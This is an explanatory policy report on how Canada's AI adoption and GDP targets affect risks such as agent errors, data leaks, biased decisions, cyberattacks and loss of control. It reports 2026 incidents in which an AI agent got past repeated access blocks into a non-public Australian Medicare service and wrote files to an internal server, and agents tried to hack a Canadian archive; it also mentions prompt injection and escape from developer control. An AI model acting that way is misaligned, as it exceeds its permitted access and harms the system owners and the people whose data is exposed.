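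Rules on frontier developers already need a justification other than adoption, because they would do little to raise the adoption rate, though they would also cost most Canadian businesses very little. A government that valued safety only as a way to win customers would tend to neglect these rules, even though they address the dangers that worry Bengio most.

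## Where would meeting the targets raise the risks?

Meeting the adoption target would mainly raise the risks of everyday use: mistakes by AI agents, leaked data, biased decisions and dependence on foreign suppliers. It would barely change the risks that worry Bengio most, loss of control and AI-aided weapons, because those depend on what a few frontier developers build, nearly all of them abroad. The risk of cyberattacks depends on both how widely AI is adopted and what those developers build.

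The GDP target may be riskier than the adoption target. Canada could reach 60 percent adoption quite safely while getting very little out of AI, because even trivial use counts and trivial use can do little harm. To raise national output by 3 percent, firms would have to give AI real work, such as paying suppliers or screening job applicants, where mistakes do more harm.

### Which risks grow with Canadian use?

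The last column is a judgment, since nobody has measured these effects.

| Risk | What mainly drives it | Effect of reaching 60 percent adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Agent errors | How many agents firms use, and what the agents may do unsupervised | Large |
| Data leaks | How many people give AI tools sensitive data | Large |
| Reliance on foreign models | How much work stops if a supplier withdraws | Large, unless firms have alternatives |
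| Biased decisions | Use in hiring, lending and public services | Moderate |
| Cyberattacks | Attackers' tools, and the number of poorly defended systems | Moderate |
| Weapons misuse | What the most capable models can do, and who can get them | Almost none |
| Loss of control | How developers train, test and contain their models | Almost none on the chance, some on the damage |

Data can leak without any attacker. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists a 2025 case in which ChatGPT use at an agency in New South Wales, Australia, exposed information about applicants to a housing program. The agency told the public nearly seven months later and restricted its staff's use of unauthorized AI tools. Every office that adopts AI creates more chances for this kind of accident, however safe the model is.

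Biased decisions would increase more slowly because few firms let AI make decisions. In 2026, less than 3 percent of all Canadian businesses had AI systems that did so. If 60 percent of businesses adopted AI and the same proportion of AI users had such systems, the share would be about 8 percent. That could still affect many people, because employers often buy the same software. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager can apply elsewhere, but a popular hiring program might mark that person down at every firm that uses it.

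Dependence on foreign suppliers grows with the number of AI users and the importance of the work they use it for. ISED warns about platforms that a foreign government could restrict or withdraw. If one foreign company supplied half of all Canadian firms that use AI, losing it would affect about 10 percent of businesses at the 2026 adoption rate and 30 percent at the target rate. If those firms had also handed payroll and ordering to AI agents, the loss would stop any of that work they no longer had the staff or practice to do by hand.

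The government promises to support open models, which a firm can download and run on its own computers. They would reduce this dependence because nobody can switch off a downloaded model from abroad. But the developer also can't monitor a downloaded model for misuse or withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous, so using open models slightly raises the risk of harm.

The target has much less effect on frontier risks. Canada produces roughly 2 percent of the world's output, so even a large rise in Canadian sales would hardly change what the leading developers can afford to build. A criminal who wants a model's help with a weapon needs only one account, and can get it whether or not local businesses use AI. Every country could say that its own customers make no difference, although together they fund the race among developers. That is a reason for joint rules on developers, but Canada would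 gain almost no safety by missing its own target.

Wider adoption could increase the harm done by a frontier AI system that escaped its developer's control, because agents would be running more of the country's payments, warehouses and clinics. As part of its support for Canadian developers, Ottawa is also helping to pay for Cohere's models, so it has some responsibility for how the company tests them.

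### If adoption rises fivefold

To illustrate the everyday risks, suppose a country has a million businesses and AI causes two incidents a year for every 100 firms that use it. Both numbers are invented, but the adoption rates are the strategy's baseline and target.

| | Firms using AI | Incidents per 100 firms | Incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 percent adoption | 120,000 | 2 | 2,400 |
| 60 percent, same rate | 600,000 | 2 | 12,000 |
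| 60 percent, same total | 600,000 | 0.4 | 2,400 |

If the incident rate per firm stays constant, five times as many adopters will have five times as many incidents. To keep the total steady, the incident rate would have to fall by 80 percent. Starting from the 2026 adoption rate of 19.2 percent, the number of adopters would roughly triple, and the incident rate would have to fall by 68 percent, or about 13 percent a year for eight years. That seems achievable for software that is improving quickly.

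The calculation assumes that new adopters are as careful as existing ones, that each firm uses AI as much as before, that the average incident does the same harm, and that firms fail independently of each other. The first assumption is doubtful because early adopters were unusually well prepared.

Agents put more strain on the other three. A firm that uses a chatbot to draft ten letters a day may let an agent take 100 actions a day. The number of incidents then depends on three things:

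incidents = firms × actions per firm × share of actions that cause harm

If five times as many firms use agents and each firm's agents take ten times as many actions, the number of harmful actions will rise fiftyfold unless agents become more reliable. To keep that number steady, the share of actions that cause harm would have to fall by 98 percent. Each incident may also do more harm, because a person can throw away a bad draft but may not be able to recover a payment that an agent has already sent.

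Shared models also make failures cluster. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance of a serious agent failure in any year. If the failures are independent, about 100 firms have one in a typical year, and almost never more than 150. If all the firms use one model and fail together, there are no failures in 99 years out of 100, and all 10,000 firms fail in the other year. Both cases average 100 failures a year, so a government that tracked only the average would miss the risk of 10,000 simultaneous failures, which no bank, insurer or police force could cope with.

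The count of AI incidents can also make adoption look worse than it is. If a clerk gets one invoice in 1,000 wrong and an AI agent gets one in 2,000 wrong, replacing the clerk creates AI incidents where there were none but halves the number of mistakes. The relevant measure is total harm, including the harm people caused before the software arrived.

### The incidents of 2026

The best-known agent incident of the year happened in Australia. According to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*, on 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, though apparently no personal Medicare information was involved. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker,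 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticized OpenAI's response.

Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) describes the delays, drawing on the Guardian, TechCrunch and OpenAI's own account. OpenAI found the intrusion in mid-August while reviewing its training and evaluation work. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, in an email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency that runs the service did not alert Australia's cyber security agency until 15 September, or ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. OpenAI has said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

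Canada has had a similar but milder case. AI agents tried to hack into Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June, according to the AI research firm Transluce (Reuters, *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says*, 2026). The tactics resembled activity that Transluce had attributed to OpenAI, but Transluce did not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security found no indication of a breach. Transluce told the government about the attempts on 28 September. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials.

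The autumn attacks on federal networks did succeed. On 30 November, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) disclosed several weeks of unauthorized activity, apparently by attackers using AI tools. Foreign minister Anita Anand said officials had discovered a related breach on 25 November in the online permit system for importing and exporting controlled goods, including firearms (Nichols, *AI-assisted cyberattack appears to have breached Canada’s military export system, government says*, 2026). Officials restored the service three days later. According to the Associated Press's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026), the government then confirmed that the attackers had stolen data, and Anand said a breach had affected about 125,000 documents.

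Canadian business adoption did not cause any of these events. The Australian agency had not bought the agent that broke into its system, and the attackers in Ottawa would have had the same tools even if no Canadian firm had used AI. The two agent cases support rules for developers, especially a duty to report incidents quickly, because neither government could protect itself during the months when it did not know what had happened.

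The federal breach has more to do with adoption. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says that many of the attackers' techniques are well known, but that AI lets them find and exploit weaknesses faster and repeat an attack across many targets. This can make small firms worth attacking. A thief who needs a day to break into a bakery's computer for $200 will probably look elsewhere, but one with a program that does it for a dollar can attack every bakery in the country. Small firms would become profitable targets just as they were connecting AI to their money, and a thief can steal more from a bakery that has given an AI agent access to its bank account.

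These cases are a poor guide to how common each risk is, because the press reports a stolen export file but usually not an agent that pays the same invoice twice. Canada does not require firms to report such mistakes, so the government has no good way to tell whether the incident rate is falling fast enough to offset the growth in adoption.

### When adoption saves lives

Slower adoption also carries risks if AI prevents harm. The government's best example is CHARTWatch, a warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. ISED says unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26 percent after the hospital started using it.

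CHARTWatch does much less than an AI agent. According to *From compute to care*, a paper on how the hospital set it up, a program collects patients' laboratory results, vital signs and basic details every hour and estimates who is at risk of getting much worse. It sends alerts about high-risk patients to the doctors' and charge nurse's phones. People decide what to do next, so a false alarm wastes time but doesn't give anyone the wrong drug.

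The 26 percent figure comes from Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024), who compared patients on the general internal medicine ward before and after the system started in November 2020. Non-palliative deaths, which exclude those of patients receiving end-of-life care, fell from 2.1 to 1.6 percent of admissions. After adjustment for differences between the two groups of patients, the risk was 26 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 45 percent lower to no change.

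Patients were not randomly assigned to CHARTWatch, so something else that changed at the hospital could explain the drop. The researchers compared the results with the heart, lung and kidney wards, which did not have the system. Deaths there also fell slightly, from 2.1 to 1.9 percent. After the researchers adjusted for that trend, the estimated reduction in deaths was 21 percent, with an interval ranging from a 50 percent reduction to a 24 percent increase. The study suggests a benefit but can't establish one.

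The SGEM (2024), a podcast that reviews emergency medicine research, raised further doubts. The "after" period fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals were changing in many ways, although the study excluded patients with COVID-19. Four of the researchers had co-invented CHARTWatch and might later receive shares in the startup that acquired it. A different outcome for seven patients would have made the main result statistically insignificant. The podcast also said that emergency departments would need their own trial. ISED nevertheless presents the example under the heading "AI in the emergency room".

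The evidence is better for a related tool, a warning system based on nurses' notes. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the system or not. The death rate was 0.55 percent in the units with the system and 0.95 percent in the others, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. Results have been mixed for systems that, like CHARTWatch, are based on vital signs and laboratory tests.

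The studies make it likely that some hospital warning systems save lives, and a rule that delayed a good one would lead to deaths. They offer little support for using agents in hospitals, because the software in these systems only makes predictions and staff decide what to do. St. Michael's also kept checking CHARTWatch, and *Equity Signals from a Deployed Early Warning Model* describes a later evaluation of how it performed for patients of different ages, sexes and neighbourhoods, and for homeless people. A hospital that buys a similar tool to meet a target but doesn't keep checking it may not get the same benefit.

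### AI agents for every student

Giving every post-secondary student access to "trusted AI agents" would help them learn to use tools that employers increasingly expect them to know, and students who can't afford a subscription would have the same chance as those who can. The Cultural Policy Hub at OCAD University in Toronto notes that the strategy doesn't define "trusted" or specify what the agents will be able to do.

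The risk depends on what the agent can access and do. An agent that only searches a library catalogue is nearly harmless. One that reads a student's email and submits forms can leak private messages, drop a course by mistake, or follow instructions hidden in a web page. The Prime Minister includes medical students in the promise, and some of them handle patients' records on hospital placements.

Even a small error rate causes regular harm when many people use a system. If a million students each had an agent that took ten actions a day, and one action in a million did damage, there would be ten damaging actions every day. A single national contract would save money but would also expose all the students to the same flaw at once.

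The agents could start with permission to read and draft, and ask the student before sending, paying, deleting or submitting anything. This would hardly slow the program. Students would lose a few seconds and learn to check the work, a skill the program should teach anyway. A few universities could try the agents for a term before the rest. Waiting until developers can show that agents reliably ignore hidden instructions would be safer but could delay the program for years, since nobody has a dependable defence. That wait makes sense for agents that handle patient records but would be excessive for one that helps plan an essay.

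The government's planned literacy training would also help if students received it before they got access to the agents. According to The Ubyssey's *Here's what Canada’s AI strategy could mean for students*, the training is meant to cover privacy risks, bias and unsafe uses.

### Faster federal procurement

The government wants to buy AI faster for its own departments. ISED expects quicker processing of applications and less paperwork for public servants. Federal contracts would also give Canadian companies revenue and a well-known customer they can mention to buyers abroad. Slow purchasing also creates a safety risk, because a department that waits three years for new software spends those years on old systems that attackers may know well.

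Meeting the targets would raise the risks if departments bought AI systems before anyone knew how they fail. If a system assessed a million benefit applications and wrongly rejected half a percent, 5,000 people would lose money they were owed, possibly before anyone noticed a pattern. Departments can also buy AI-generated work without meaning to. The AI Incident Database records that in 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte cited nonexistent works in a 439,000-dollar report for an Australian government department. Deloitte later acknowledged using generative AI for the report and refunded part of the fee.

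The cheapest safeguard is for one federal team to test each product and share the results with all departments. This might save time, since departments would not have to repeat the work. Contracts could require suppliers to disclose their use of AI and report serious failures within days. A department could also start by using a product on a small share of its cases and compare the results with those of its staff before expanding.

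Human review of every decision costs much more. ISED promises a "human-in-the-loop" for meaningful decisions. If an official spent ten minutes on each of a million applications, the review would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for around 100 people. Officials under pressure might also accept whatever the program suggested. It would be better to have people review all rejections, because a wrongful rejection does the most harm to an applicant, and a random sample of approvals, to catch wrongful approvals.

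### Wider use of health data

Canada's public hospitals hold a lot of information in separate systems. The government is paying to link health datasets and to extend the VITAL hospital platform to five more provinces. Researchers could then train warning systems on a wider range of patients, find rare side effects of drugs, and test whether a tool that works in Toronto also works in Halifax. This would make hospitals that adopt AI safer, because a model trained on one city's patients may perform badly on another's.

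Linking records also makes a breach worse, because a thief who gets into one system can reach records from many hospitals. Removing names gives only limited protection. In a hypothetical neighbourhood of 20,000 people whose ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80, there are about 29,200 possible birth dates, or about 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. That is about one resident for every three combinations, so roughly 70 percent of residents would share theirs with no one else. Anyone who knew a neighbour's birth date and sex could probably pick out that neighbour's hospital file, even with the name removed.

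Researchers can avoid much of this danger by working inside a secure system. Approved programs run where the data is stored, the system records every query, and only summary results leave. Setting this up costs money and takes months, but it adds little delay to each later study. Replacing birth dates with birth years would also help, because in the example about 125 people would then share each combination of birth year and sex.

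Asking every patient to consent to every study would give people much more control but would greatly slow research. It could also distort the results, such as if older or sicker patients were less likely to answer. A general right to opt out is a reasonable compromise for hospital research. Commercial use deserves stricter terms, because patients who would gladly help a hospital may object to helping a company sell a product. A large data breach would set back AI adoption in health care.

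### Federal stakes in AI companies

Ottawa could buy shares in AI firms through the strategy's growth fund and perhaps through its new sovereign wealth fund. ISED gives four reasons for doing so. France, Japan and the United States already do it. Public money helps companies grow without moving abroad, and nearly 70 percent of Canadian-led startups end up with headquarters outside Canada. Taxpayers share in the profits if a company succeeds. Finally, foreign governments have less leverage over a country that has its own models, which matters most in defence.

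Carney also defends a strong domestic industry on safety grounds, saying it means AI companies will be accountable to Canadian law on privacy and security (Baxter, 2026). This is a serious argument, because if Cohere moved to California, Canada would lose most of its power to inspect how the company builds its models, and Canadian departments might have to send sensitive work to suppliers they had even less influence over.

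Ottawa would be an owner, a customer and a rule-maker at once. Its interest in raising the company's value could conflict with getting a good product at a low price and keeping the public safe. If the Canadian AI Safety Institute found a serious flaw in a Cohere model a week before several departments renewed their contracts, the government should demand a repair or buy elsewhere, and it should warn everyone else who uses the model. But it would lose money as an owner by doing either.

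If Ottawa invests the full $1.6 billion it has announced for Cohere, a warning that cut the company's value by 10 percent would take $160 million off the government's stake, more than three times the safety institute's new funding. This financial interest could also bias officials against Cohere's competitors. They might write certification criteria that Cohere already meets, then describe the rejection of a foreign rival as a safety measure.

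Governments have handled such conflicts before, since many own railways, power companies or banks that they also regulate. Owning shares can also help safety, because an investor may demand test results as a condition of investing. But at the reported valuation, the announced investment would buy less than 5 percent of Cohere. A stake that small would probably make ministers care about the company's share price without giving them control of the company.

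Separating the government's roles as owner, customer and regulator would cause little delay. An independent fund could hold the shares, departments could consider rival bids and publish the reasons for each large purchase, and a regulator outside the industry department could set and enforce the rules. The safety institute would need the power to publish a damaging test result without a minister's approval. Ottawa could go further and refuse to buy from any company in which it holds shares. That would remove the conflict between owner and customer, but it would have serious drawbacks. The government would have to give up either the investment or its plan to be the company's anchor customer, and departments might end up more dependent on foreign models.
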